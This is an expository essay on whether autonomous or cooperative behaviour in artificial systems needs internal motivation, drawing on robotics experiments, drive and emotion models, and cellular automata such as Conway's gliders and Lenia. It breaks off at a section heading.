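# Whether autonomous or cooperative behaviour in artificial systems requires internal motivation

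## What the question asks and how motivation is defined

Researchers in artificial intelligence, biology and philosophy call something "autonomous" if it keeps acting without anyone steering it at each step. The word covers very different things. In a very simple computer simulation, a small pattern of cells called the glider travels diagonally across a grid until something gets in its way. A thermostat set to 21°C reads 18°C and runs the boiler until the room is warm. A rat whose blood glucose has dropped walks to the food and eats. A software agent, meaning a program built around a language model, is asked how generative AI has affected the American economy, and it searches, reads and writes until it has an answer. Most people would say that the rat wants something, and few would say so of the glider. The thermostat and the software agent are harder to classify.

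The question is whether an artificial system needs an internal drive, such as hunger, to act on its own or to benefit others. Many psychologists and AI researchers have thought it does. But researchers in artificial life, the study of simulations and machines with some of the properties of living things, have built systems that move, repair themselves, copy themselves or cooperate without being given any such drive. Whether these systems count as counterexamples depends heavily on what "autonomy" and "motivation" mean, and several well-known definitions settle the question without evidence.

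### Senses of autonomy

*Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) sorted the uses of the word in artificial life research into two groups. A system has behavioural autonomy if it acts for a stretch of time without step-by-step outside control, whatever the inner cause. It has constitutive autonomy if it continually produces and maintains itself, as a living cell does when it builds the molecules and membrane it is made of.

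The behavioural sense is easy to satisfy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks used it for robots that carry their own power and computing. Some engineers extend it to remotely controlled Mars rovers, and the computer scientist Stan Franklin included thermostats. Froese and colleagues complain that such an inclusive concept risks becoming meaningless. The constitutive sense, by contrast, is too restrictive. Francisco Varela, one of the biologists who developed the theory of self-production, held that a system either has this property or lacks it. Every robot of 2007 failed by that standard, because nothing a robot did affected whether it continued to exist as a unit.

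A third sense is setting one's own goals. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "weak autonomy" for the ability to act on one's own judgment toward goals given from outside, and "strong autonomy" for systems that set their own goals and values.

Writing on present-day AI agents often uses "autonomy" in the behavioural sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) measures autonomy by how far a designer lets an agent run without involving its user. It separates this from ability, since an agent with the same skills could consult its user at every turn or never. Two other papers go beyond the behavioural sense in different ways. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous when nobody retains authority over how it pursues its goals, and those goals may come from anywhere, including training or a complete handover by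 a previous owner. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) denies autonomy to the trading programs on financial exchanges because they rigidly execute strategies that someone programmed in advance, a criterion that would also rule out the glider and probably the thermostat.

### Senses of motivation

In 1991 the ethologist David McFarland defined "motivation" differently for automata and autonomous agents. In an automaton, whether machine or animal, motivation is the part of its total state that determines its behaviour. An autonomous agent has some control over itself, and its motivational state also includes an evaluation of the likely consequences of its possible actions against some criterion.

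Under the first meaning, the answer is trivially yes, because every dynamical system has a state that determines what it does. *A history of studies of agency* (Baltieri, 2023) gives the standard definition of a deterministic dynamical system as a set of states X and a map α from X to X, so that each state fixes the next one: x(t+1) = α(x(t)). A ball rolling downhill has such a state, which consists of its position and velocity. If that counts as motivation, then every autonomous system is motivated, but so is the ball. People who ask whether autonomy needs motivation are not asking whether a system needs to be in some state.

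The second meaning is demanding, since a thermostat does not evaluate consequences and neither do many animals, at least for much of what they do. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) recounts that McFarland argued in 1989 that even human behaviour is not truly goal-directed, and that natural selection had programmed people to believe otherwise.

In a more useful sense, between these two, motivation is an internal state that varies and makes a system favour some outcomes over others. Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, give the usual reason for believing in such states. The same stimulus does not always produce the same response, and if the external situation hasn't changed, the difference must be internal. A rat that has just eaten ignores a pellet it would have run for an hour earlier. Luck and d'Inverno write each motivation as a triple (m, v,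 b), where m is the kind (hunger, curiosity, fear), v is a number for its strength, and b records whether the strength is fixed or variable. Hunger grows while the agent goes without food and shrinks when it feeds, and the strongest motivation, or any that passes a threshold, controls what the agent does. This makes the idea concrete enough to look for in a program. Their triples also allow motivations of constant strength, which the middle sense excludes because a preference that never changes is hard to tell apart from the rest of the design.

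The thermostat is still a borderline case. The gap between its setting and the room temperature varies, and that gap switches the boiler on. But the thermostat favours only one outcome, and always to the same degree, whereas hunger changes what a rat will give up for food. Reasonable people could classify the thermostat either way, so it makes a poor test case.

### Autonomy as generating one's own goals

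*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) is the best-known attempt to connect the two concepts. It uses a formal specification language and starts from objects, which have attributes and can take part in actions. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment. The goal may belong to someone else, so a cup that holds my coffee is my agent for storing coffee, and goes back to being an object when no one is using it. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can generate goals. For example, greed is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank.

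They argue for this with a regress. The cup gets its goal from me, and a hired robot gets its goal from the factory. The chain has to end with an agent that generates goals from its own motivations instead of adopting them. They imagine a robot with three motivations: achievement (fixing tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). When its battery runs low, it stops fixing tyres and forms the goal of recharging. They conclude that "an autonomous agent must necessarily be a motivated agent."

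The conclusion is true of autonomy as they define it, but we learn little about behaviour from it. In their scheme, a robot that rivets panels all day unattended is an agent but not an autonomous one if it has no motivations, so they accept that a machine can work unattended without them. The regress shows that borrowed goals must have a source, but not that everything that acts unattended has a goal.

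d'Inverno and Luck (2012), in *Creativity through Autonomy and Interaction*, say that no agent is truly autonomous if its goals come from external sources. Yet a designer gave the tyre robot its hunger, much as natural selection gave the rat its own. The theory allows motivations to come from outside but not goals, and this distinction seems too slight to decide whether an agent is autonomous. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* drops the requirement that an agent generate its own goals. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which reports experiments on how people assign causes, still counts generating its own goals as part of what makes an AI system self-directed.

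Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, defines the autonomy of behaviour partly by a different internal condition, that the system keeps certain essential variables within bounds. Under that definition, an autonomous system must have something like a drive. Evidence can bear on the question only if "autonomous" describes behaviour and "motivation" names something that the behaving system might lack.

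### Goals, drives, affect and cooperation

An explicit goal is an internal representation of an outcome that a system uses to choose its actions. Okasha describes one way this can work: the system holds an inner state that stands for the goal, compares it with how things actually are, and acts to reduce the difference by changing how things are. By this test, a thermostat's setting is a very crude explicit goal, even though the householder chose it. *Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders, do not pass the test, although they seem to. They make long detours around obstacles, losing sight of the prey on the way, as if they had planned the route, but experiments that Okasha cites found that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view. An observer may still find it useful to say that the spider is trying to get behind its prey. This is goal attribution, a description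 that is justified by predicting behaviour and makes no claim about what is inside the system.

A drive is a motivation tied to an internal variable that the system keeps within bounds, such as stored energy or body temperature, which humans keep between about 36.5 and 37.5°C. Nikolaou and Crombag, in *Motivated behaviour*, trace the idea to the psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed in 1943 that animals act to relieve deprivation. Drives are only part of motivation, because a tone that an animal has learned to associate with food can make it press a lever even when it is full.

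Affect covers emotions and sensations, and it can be functional or felt. Functional affect is an internal state that functions as an emotion does, for example by setting priorities, whether or not anything is felt. Felt affect is an emotion or sensation that someone experiences. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* allows for this distinction by listing feeling as one of five loosely coordinated components of emotion, alongside changes in thinking, readiness to act, expression and physiology. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) use "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour in a language model that depend on its internal representations of emotion concepts, and add that these do not imply any experience. The two kinds of affect require different evidence. An experimenter can find a functional state and interfere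 with it, but *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* acknowledges that science has no reliable access to feelings, even those of other animals. Anyone who claims that a system cooperates without feeling anything is therefore relying on a background assumption about which things feel. Nearly everyone assumes that a grid of cells does not.

Cooperation is behaviour, intended or not, that benefits another while the one who acts loses something or forgoes a gain. D'Inverno and Luck define it more narrowly. In their account, two autonomous agents cooperate only when each considers it advantageous, and an agent adopts another's goal only to satisfy a motivation of its own. This again makes motivation necessary by definition, and it excludes bacteria that release a substance that feeds their neighbours.

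### Automata, selection, reward and the prisoner's dilemma

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each updated repeatedly by the same rule based on the states of its neighbours. The most famous is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Every cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The rule uses only the states of a cell and its neighbours, so any larger pattern that travels or persists on the grid does so without an instruction to.

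Selection is the process by which variants that last longer or copy themselves better become more common, without anyone choosing them. Suppose each copy of one program becomes three copies every round, and each copy of another becomes two. Starting from one of each, the first outnumbers the second by about 58 to 1 after ten rounds. Neither program has to prefer being numerous. Okasha points out that Darwinism rules out a goal for evolution itself but leaves open whether organisms have goals.

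Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system observes its situation and acts, and the training procedure computes a number called the reward. The procedure then adjusts the system to make actions that led to more reward more likely. It usually gives later rewards less weight, and is designed to raise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. Reward is not necessarily the system's motivation, because the procedure uses it to make these adjustments and the trained system need not represent it. A developer can delete the reward calculation after training and the system will behave as before. In psychology, B. F. Skinner similarly showed how consequences shape what animals do, and thought that talk of inner states only distracted from the link between behaviour and outcome. However, the difference between a hungry rat and a full one is hard to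 explain without inner states.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of cooperation that lowers the cooperator's own payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and that the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R; if both defect, each gets P; if only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, for instance 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets P instead of R. For repeated play, theorists usually add that 2R > T + S, so that players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting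 each other. A player who cooperates gives up T − R if the other cooperates and P − S if the other defects, and the other player gains R − S or T − P respectively, so this fits the definition of cooperation above. The payoffs can be money, but they can also be numbers of offspring or copies, which the players don't have to want.

### What a counterexample refutes

The claim that motivation is necessary for autonomous behaviour means that every system that behaves autonomously has motivation. One clear case of a system that behaves autonomously without motivation would refute it. A defender can respond that the behaviour is not autonomous or that the system does have some motivation.

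The second reply can make the claim impossible to test. Schultheiss and Wirth (2018) illustrate the problem with an observer who explains aggressive behaviour by an aggression drive, when the only evidence for the drive is the aggressive behaviour. The same reasoning could attribute a drive to any behaviour. Avoiding this circularity requires independent evidence about the inside of the system, which biologists work hard to get from brains and hormones. Simple artificial systems help here because their whole mechanism can be inspected. For example, anyone can read the rule of the Game of Life and check that it contains no variable for hunger.

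A counterexample shows only that the behaviour it exhibits can occur without motivation. The single-celled *Euglena* has an eyespot and swims toward light, and the University of Basel's *The Evolution of Cognition* treats this as an automatic response that came before motivation in evolution. If that is right, a living thing can seek out what it needs without motivation in the middle sense, but it does not follow that an animal could weigh food against danger without it. The counterexample is also compatible with other claims about motivation. Motivation might be sufficient for autonomy, so that whatever has it acts autonomously. It might be useful, if agents with a drive do better than otherwise similar agents without one. It might be usual, in that most known autonomous systems have it. If a learning agent's performance collapsed when its drive was switched off, that would show that this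 agent relied on the drive, but would leave open whether another design could manage without one.

A claim that something is necessary may also apply only under certain conditions. Herbert Simon's argument for emotion is that a mind with several needs and a single stream of attention must have some way of interrupting itself. A glider is not a counterexample, because it has no needs.

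## Design arguments that an autonomous agent needs motives or emotions

Arguments that an autonomous agent needs motives or emotions come largely from people thinking about how to design one. They start with a practical problem, such as an agent having more needs than it can attend to at once, and argue that the solution has to be something like a motive or an emotion.

The best-known argument of this kind is Simon's *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). The psychologist Ulric Neisser had objected that people think with emotion and pursue several motives at once, while computer programs do neither. Simon answered with a theory of the human mind as an information processor that has emotions and many motives.

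### Simon's argument from interruption

The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A mind is a serial processor, which means that only a few things can go on in it at a time.
2. It serves an organism with several needs.
3. The organism lives in a world of threats and opportunities that it cannot predict, and some of them require a quick response.
4. Such a mind therefore needs a way to stop working on one goal and turn to another, and a way for something urgent to interrupt it.
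5. The interrupting mechanism has the properties that people usually ascribe to emotion.

Part of the evidence for the first premise is that people can attend to only a few things at once. Simon adds that if parts of a mind work in parallel and depend on each other, something has to coordinate them, and that the coordinator will work serially.

Stopping is the easier requirement to meet. Simon lists four conditions for ending work on a goal: the mind has achieved it, has achieved it well enough, has run out of time, or has tried a set of methods that all failed. He calls the last two impatience and discouragement, but they are only stopping rules of a kind that chess programs already used.

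Once a processor can stop, several needs can share it by queuing. Hunger evokes the goal of finding food, and that goal waits until the processor has finished with the current one. This works if the needs take up a small part of the available time and each gives notice early enough. For needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, a fixed timetable will do. Simon says explicitly that none of this requires emotion. (He uses "motivation" here in a broad sense, for whatever controls attention at a given time.)

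Because a queue fails when something cannot wait, Simon proposes a program that checks almost continuously for urgent conditions and can set aside whatever else is running. The trigger might be a loud noise, a bodily need such as extreme thirst, or an alarming memory. In people, a sudden loud noise interrupts what they are doing, arouses the body and produces a feeling. Simon's theory covers the interruption and largely ignores the arousal and the feeling.

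### A robot that surveys, recharges and dodges rocks

Suppose a robot surveys a quarry. Its battery lasts 100 minutes, each survey takes 30 minutes, and the charger is never more than 10 minutes away. Rocks sometimes fall, giving the robot two seconds to move.

With only a queue, the robot finishes each task before starting the next. It can still keep its battery charged if the request to recharge comes early enough. The request may arrive just after a 30-minute survey has begun, and the trip to the charger can take 10 minutes, so at least 40 minutes of charge must remain when it arrives. In general, the warning level must be at least L + d, where L is the length of the longest task and d is the longest trip to the charger. No warning level helps with the rocks, however, because the program for moving out of the way would join the queue and might wait half an hour.

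If the designer adds an interrupt, a small program checks the camera for moving objects and the battery for low charge ten times a second. When a rock approaches, the program records how far the survey has got, moves the robot and then resumes the survey. Because the robot can now leave a survey half finished, the battery warning level can also drop from 40 minutes to 10, plus a safety margin.

Simon's first premise can be weakened from a serial mind to a single body, which makes the argument stronger. A modern robot can have many processors, so a separate circuit could watch for rocks without disturbing the survey, but the circuit and the survey program would still need the same wheels, and the robot can only be in one place. The third premise is harder to do without. Simon concedes that a queue is adequate in a benign environment. He also expects interruptions to become rarer with practice.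 For example, a novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled one can talk and steer at the same time.

The conclusion that such an agent needs an interrupt is convincing, but an interrupt is much less than an emotion. Simon mentions EPAM, a program that simulated people memorising nonsense syllables. It could interrupt its learning to attend to a new syllable, and few people would call it emotional. Simon may be right that emotions act as interrupts in humans, but it doesn't follow that every interrupt is an emotion. The quarry robot has a scheduler with priorities. The argument was never meant to show that the robot feels anything, and one could call the scheduler functional affect because it sets priorities as fear does. But by that standard, any computer that stops what it is doing when someone presses a key also has functional affect.

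It does not quite show that the robot needs a drive either. The battery reading is part of a drive, but the robot could return to the charger after every survey, whatever the reading. This would waste time, and the robot would have to carry more charge than it usually needed. A fixed routine can replace the drive if time and charge are plentiful, but if they are scarce and the battery drains unpredictably, a robot that responds to its actual charge will do better. In a harsh enough environment, it may be the only kind that survives.

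### Slow states that prevent dithering

An agent that can interrupt itself may do so too often. Suppose the quarry robot always attends to whichever need is more urgent. After a minute at the charger, charging is slightly less urgent than surveying, so the robot drives off, but it soon has to return. In *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection*, Bryson (2008) calls this dithering and argues that animals avoid it with hormones and other chemical signals. Nerve cell firing changes behaviour within tens of milliseconds, and learning changes it over much longer periods. Chemical states typically last for minutes or more, long enough for an animal to finish feeding. Bryson treats drives and emotions as states of this intermediate length and argues that artificial agents acting in real time need something similar.

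Bryson's version for artificial agents is a latch, made of two thresholds and one bit of memory. The quarry robot might start charging when its battery falls to 20% and stop at 90%. At 50% it keeps charging if it was already charging, and otherwise keeps surveying. The bit records which it was doing. She suggests that the same mechanism could serve for emotions with the timing reversed, because hunger builds slowly and eating reduces it quickly, whereas fear rises quickly and fades slowly.

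Strict latches caused a new problem in Bryson's simulations of monkeys. If a grooming partner left too early, a monkey could spend five minutes looking for another, then be satisfied after five more seconds of grooming. Bryson therefore let agents reconsider their priorities after an interruption. She reports a comparison of how much time agents with no latch, a strict latch or this flexible latch had for low-priority activities while still doing enough to stay alive. Latched agents always had more time than unlatched ones. Interruptions made strict latches less efficient, and flexible latches reduced that loss.

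This supports a claim about efficiency. The comparison varied the latch, not the drives, so it shows that persistence helps agents that already have several needs. The benefit also depends on switching taking time or energy. An agent with food and water side by side would lose little by alternating between them.

Bryson's earlier work includes a robot without latched drives. It moved around a crowded environment using a list of priorities, each checked at a set rate. For example, the robot read its sensors seven times a second and could announce a low battery once every two minutes. Bryson says this system worked reasonably well on mobile robots. But the rates were difficult to choose, and the system could not reproduce the way animals move between very different activities over a day. Slowly changing internal states seem to matter more when an agent operates for longer and its activities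 are more varied.

A latched drive is clearly a motivation, but the argument does not require the agent to feel it. Bryson notes in passing that flexible latching resembles two models of consciousness, but adds that a system for weighing drives does not explain everything people mean by "consciousness".

### A simulated robot with emotions, and then without them

Gadanho and Hallam (1999), in *Emotion-triggered Learning in Autonomous Robot Control*, built an emotion model into a robot that learned by reinforcement, and used the model to detect the events that mattered for learning. They found that the robot learned more efficiently with the emotion model than with more traditional ways of detecting such events.

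*Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task* (Gadanho, 2003) describes a later version of this work. A small simulated robot in a maze had to keep its energy up, avoid collisions and keep moving. These goals conflicted. To get energy, the robot had to bump into one of two lights and then quickly turn round, because it absorbed energy through sensors at its back. Each light ran out after a few uses and took time to recover, so the robot also had to travel between them. It had three ready-made behaviours (avoiding obstacles, seeking light and following walls) and had to learn when to use each.

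In the original controller, an emotion model did two jobs. It supplied the reward, and it signalled when the robot should choose a behaviour again. Gadanho then replaced the emotion model with three variables, each with a target range: energy, welfare (which drops when the robot collides with something) and activity. The reward, which she calls well-being, was

φ = 0.6s + Σ w(t + 0.2p),

where the sum runs over the three variables. The term s is 1 if every variable is on target or improving, and otherwise zero or negative, depending on the worst deviation. For each variable, t is positive when it has just changed to a better state and negative when it has changed to a worse one, and p is a prediction of such a change. The weights w are 1 for energy, 0.6 for welfare and 0.4 for activity.

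Changes and predicted changes also prompted the robot to choose again. Each variable had a latch much like Bryson's. Energy, for example, left its target state when it fell to 0.6 of the maximum and returned only when it reached 0.9. A robot that stood still would eventually run out of events and never choose again, so Gadanho also counted long inactivity as a predicted failure. This is close to what Simon calls impatience.

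Gadanho ran each controller in 100 trials of three million steps. These are the averages for the last 500,000 steps, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Controller | Energy (maximum 1) | Steps with collisions | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three target variables | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 1.21% ± 0.39 | 1.68 ± 0.03 |
| Emotion model | 0.54 ± 0.01 | 2.14% ± 0.58 | 1.98 ± 0.02 |
| Random choice of behaviour | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 3.74% ± 0.16 | 0.83 ± 0.01 |

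The robot did slightly better on energy and collisions without the emotion model, although it covered less ground. Gadanho still calls the new system inspired by emotion, and one can reasonably describe its well-being value as functional affect. But the explicit model of emotions proved unnecessary. The new system kept a set of drives and a rule for when to reconsider, much as one would expect from Simon's and Bryson's arguments.

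The experiment does not show that the drives were necessary. The random controller had no drives, but it also did not learn, so either difference could explain its failure. A direct test would compare two learning robots that differ only in whether they have a drive. The drives in this robot also had two functions. They determined the reward during learning, and the current values of the three variables were among the inputs the robot used to choose a behaviour. A designer could remove one function and keep the other.

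### Bodies that can fail

In all these designs, an engineer decides what the robot needs. Some researchers think such robots are therefore not really autonomous, and that real motivation requires a body, or something like one, that the agent must maintain.

Baxter (2008), in *On the role of emotion in biological and robotic autonomy*, summarises the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke's argument that an autonomous robot needs more than sensors and motors. Its behaviour must also be connected to processes like those that keep an animal's internal conditions stable, for example by making it keep its battery level within a range. Ziemke objects that the "emotions" in many robots are variables that designers added arbitrarily and that regulate nothing in the robot's body.

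Ziemke uses "emotion" in the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's very broad sense, which covers everything from regulating metabolism through drives to feelings such as anger. In that sense, a robot that regulates its battery already has the lowest level of emotion. Whether it needs the higher levels is a separate question, and Ziemke accepts that nobody has established that a self or consciousness requires a self-producing body. Ziemke and Lowe (2009), in *On the Role of Emotion in Embodied Cognitive Architectures*, make the milder claim that emotion is "useful" in both brains and robots.

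Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, go further and argue that designers cannot add autonomy as a function. They define an autonomous system as a network of processes that sustain one another and would run down in isolation. This is close to constitutive autonomy, though they do not require the system to build a physical body. To show the problem with treating autonomy as a function, they built a simulated agent that moves left and right under falling shapes. An external signal set whether it should catch circles and avoid diamonds or do the reverse, and the best agents were right more than 85% of the time. They then replaced the signal with a small oscillating circuit of two artificial neurons. When a shape came into view, the circuit settled into one of two states, depending on where it was in its cycle. The agent now sometimes caught circles and sometimes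 avoided them, without an external signal determining which.

They deny that this agent is autonomous. The circuit could just as well be in another room, sending its signals by remote control, so it amounts to a small controller for the rest of the agent. This is a good objection to equating autonomy with having a goal-setting module, but remote control doesn't decide the matter, since a rat's hunger circuits could in principle also work by radio from another room. The important difference is that those circuits would die if the rat stopped eating, while the oscillator runs regardless of what the agent catches.

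Their preferred model has no separate part for setting goals. They used artificial evolution, which repeatedly selects and varies the best-performing controllers, to produce a simulated robot that chooses between two lights, A and B. Selection favoured robots whose neurons fired within one set of ranges when the robot approached A and within another when it approached B. If the firing left these ranges, the connections between neurons changed until it returned. Over 100 trials, the robot approached B for the first 25, switched to A for about 35, and then switched back to B. While committed to one light, it approached that light almost wherever the experimenters placed the two. Around the switches, its choice depended much more on the lights' positions.

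Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that no internal variable labelled "Motivation" will capture a preference. But by the usual middle definition, this robot has motivation, because the state of its whole network varies and makes it favour one light. This motivation is spread across the network, so an experimenter would find it harder to remove than a battery reading. Pessoa (2017) similarly argues in *Do Intelligent Robots Need Emotion?* that designers should merge emotion with every part of a robot's architecture.

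Di Paolo and Iizuka admit that even their better robot is not fully autonomous. They fixed the ranges in advance, and only artificial evolution links the lights to the network's stability, whereas food supplies what an animal's metabolism needs. Their argument therefore concerns what a system is. It gives no reason to think a machine needs a motive to work unattended, since the shape-catching agent already does so without one.

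Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask whose goals are meant when researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, as they often do. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overriding goal of self-preservation. They propose building robots from soft materials with embedded sensors, so that the robots can be damaged and can detect the damage. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their expectation that "basic goals and values would be organically discovered" by such a robot rather than set by its designers.

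Unlike Simon's argument, this one assumes that the agent must look after a body that can fail. A robot that people keep charged and repaired has little use for signals about its own condition. The case for a drive is strongest when the robot must maintain itself and its needs vary unpredictably, because it then needs some way to respond to its condition. Even then, the goal of self-preservation would come from the engineers who chose the fragile materials and the learning procedure. Moving from a drive to a feeling also requires assuming that regulating a body in the right way produces in machines what it produces in animals. Man and Damasio say only that such machines might acquire "equivalents to feeling" under certain conditions.

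Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) later tested the benefits of vulnerability without a physical body. In *Need is All You Need*, they made a neural network whose decisions about the data affected its own computing machinery. They then changed the correct labels over time, so that what the network had learned became wrong. The vulnerable network adapted better than one without this feature, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. The paper claims a benefit "under certain conditions". This result is evidence that vulnerability can help a learner, but not that learning requires it.

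Man and Damasio also suggest that a robot capable of genuine feeling would behave ethically and sociably if its feelings were necessarily linked to those of others. If so, linked feelings would be sufficient for cooperation but might not be necessary. Even their sufficiency is doubtful, because an agent distressed by another's need could relieve its distress by moving away. Experiments on homeostatic coupling, in which one agent's internal deficit changes another's internal state, can test a version of the idea without assuming that either agent feels anything.

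### When a designer might need artificial emotion

*Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey, defines artificial emotion as the integration of emotion states into an AI system's internal representations and decisions. This definition is functional and does not imply that the system feels anything. The survey argues that narrow or purely computational tasks do not require artificial emotion, and that it may make a system less efficient. One reported worry is that an agent with negative emotions might attend to them at the expense of its task. But the survey says that some emotional mechanism, meaning a controlled internal drive and a system for evaluating outcomes, "may become necessary" for highly autonomous general-purpose AI or for more natural interaction with people. It later calls such a mechanism "likely indispensable" for autonomous, socially embedded general AI,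 but gives little additional evidence.

They cite AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a system that works without emotional mechanisms. They also cite the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who expects autonomous agents to have the equivalent of emotions because they will have built-in costs and a trained component that predicts outcomes. AlphaGo has a trained network that estimates its chance of winning. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that autonomous agents need emotions if emotion means something like fear or frustration, but close to a confirming case if emotion means predicting how well things will go.

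Li and colleagues also rate how far researchers have implemented each function of artificial emotion. They mark homeostatic drives as "Absent", meaning that they found no implementation. This is too harsh, since Gadanho's robot had three homeostatic variables in 2003, and Li and colleagues describe robots that become more cautious as their batteries run down. But if such drives are as rare in current AI as the rating suggests, their claim that highly autonomous AI will need them is a forecast. To test it, researchers would have to compare agents with and without drives in the same demanding environment.

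## Moving and self-maintaining patterns in cellular automata

Gadanho's robot had to maintain its energy because its designer gave it an energy variable. In a typical cellular automaton, the designer writes one rule for single cells and adds no such variable. Yet some of the larger patterns that result move, keep their shape and turn away from obstacles.

### How a glider travels

In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell needs two or three live neighbours to survive, and a dead cell needs exactly three to come alive. All the cells change at the same moment. A glider has five live cells (marked # here) and returns to its original shape after four steps:

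```
start     step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the left-hand cell in the row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. The dead cell below the middle of that row and the dead cell at the left of the second row come alive because each touches three live cells. In each later step, two cells die and two come alive. After two steps the glider is a mirror image of itself, and after four it is one cell further down and one further right.

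"The glider travels" therefore describes where the live cells are. No cell moves or stores a direction, and the glider's direction depends only on how its five live cells are arranged.

Conway did not design the Game of Life to produce moving patterns. Martin Gardner, whose magazine column made the game famous in 1970, lists Conway's aims in *Wheels, Life, and Other Mathematical Amusements*. No starting pattern should have a simple proof that it could grow without limit, some patterns should appear to grow without limit, and some simple patterns should change for a long time before dying out, freezing or beginning to repeat. Gardner counts the glider, which moves across the grid, among Conway's discoveries.

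Gliders also form without anyone drawing or selecting them. Beer (2020), in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, randomly filled 100 by 100 grids and counted the gliders over time. If each cell is alive with probability p, the chance that a given place holds a glider at the start is 16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷, because a glider has 16 versions (counting its rotations and reflections), each with five live cells and 17 dead cells around them. The chance is highest when p is about 0.23, which gives roughly one glider per grid. Almost all of these first gliders collide with whatever is next to them and disappear at once. But new ones keep forming as the grid changes, and for p between 0.2 and 0.6 their number peaks after about 60 steps and then slowly falls towards zero.

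### What a glider can survive

Beer uses the glider as a toy model of a living individual. He argues that the states of its cells at one step produce the states that make up the glider at the next, so it counts as self-producing on one interpretation of the theory Varela developed with the biologist Humberto Maturana. He counts the 17 dead cells as part of the glider because a live cell among them could disrupt the glider's next step.

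If this is right, a glider has a minimal kind of constitutive autonomy. Unlike a living cell, though, it doesn't have to take in energy or replace its parts to persist, and on an empty grid it lasts forever. Beer acknowledges that a more realistic physics would require a flow of energy and material.

Another 24 cells surround the glider's 22. Each can be alive or dead, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible surroundings. Beer tried all of them around each of the glider's two basic shapes, which he calls the wedge and the rocket, and checked whether a glider was still there one step later. The surroundings that a glider survives make up its "cognitive domain", a term from Maturana and Varela that does not imply thought.

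The glider proved extremely fragile. Of all the possible surroundings, 99.57% destroy a wedge and 99.87% destroy a rocket, and most of the rest only delay its destruction. A wedge survives one step in 72,440 surroundings. If the grid then runs on by itself, the wedge survives two steps in only 4,458 of them and more than ten in 2,241, or about one in 7,500 of all the possible surroundings. Beer later derived every possible "life" of a glider on sufficiently small grids in *Bittorio revisited*.

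Beer also sorted the surroundings a glider can survive by what the glider does next and found six classes. Three leave its direction unchanged, two reverse it and one turns it 90 degrees. The response depends on the glider's shape as well as its surroundings, and some surroundings that destroy a rocket only reorient a wedge.

Luck and d'Inverno argue that motivations explain varying responses to the same stimulus. The glider is a difficulty for this argument because its responses also vary, depending on which of its two shapes it is in. An undisturbed glider alternates between these shapes every step, and neither makes it favour one outcome over another. A varying response is therefore good evidence of an internal state, but not necessarily of a motivation such as hunger.

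Even whether a glider "survives" depends on a choice by the observer. Beer treats a later glider as the same one if it lies entirely within the area the earlier one could have affected. When a glider reverses, one could equally say that it was destroyed and another formed in its place, heading the other way.

### Lenia

Gliders in Life are too fragile to get past much. Lenia, which Bert Wang-Chak Chan introduced in 2019, is a smoother version of the game in which a cell can have any value from 0 to 1 and changes by small amounts. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, write its rule as

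A(t+1) = clip(A(t) + Δt · G(K ∗ A(t))).

A(t) is the grid at time t. K ∗ A(t) gives each cell a weighted average of the values around it, with weights that depend only on distance. The growth function G turns that average into growth or decay, Δt sets the size of the step, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose G is positive for averages between 0.1 and 0.2 and negative otherwise. A cell's value rises if its surroundings average 0.15 and falls if they average 0.05 or 0.4. If Δt is 0.1 and G is 0.5, a cell at 0.60 rises to 0.65.

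For some choices of K and G, compact patterns move across the grid and keep their form. Researchers call these patterns solitons, although *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space* (Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) lists their exact definition as an open problem. The patterns can also depend on details of the simulation. *Continuous Game of Life* (2026) notes that Lenia's gliders tend to become unstable and vanish as the time step shrinks towards zero, though gliders do exist in a reformulated version without clipping.

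### A search for patterns that get past obstacles

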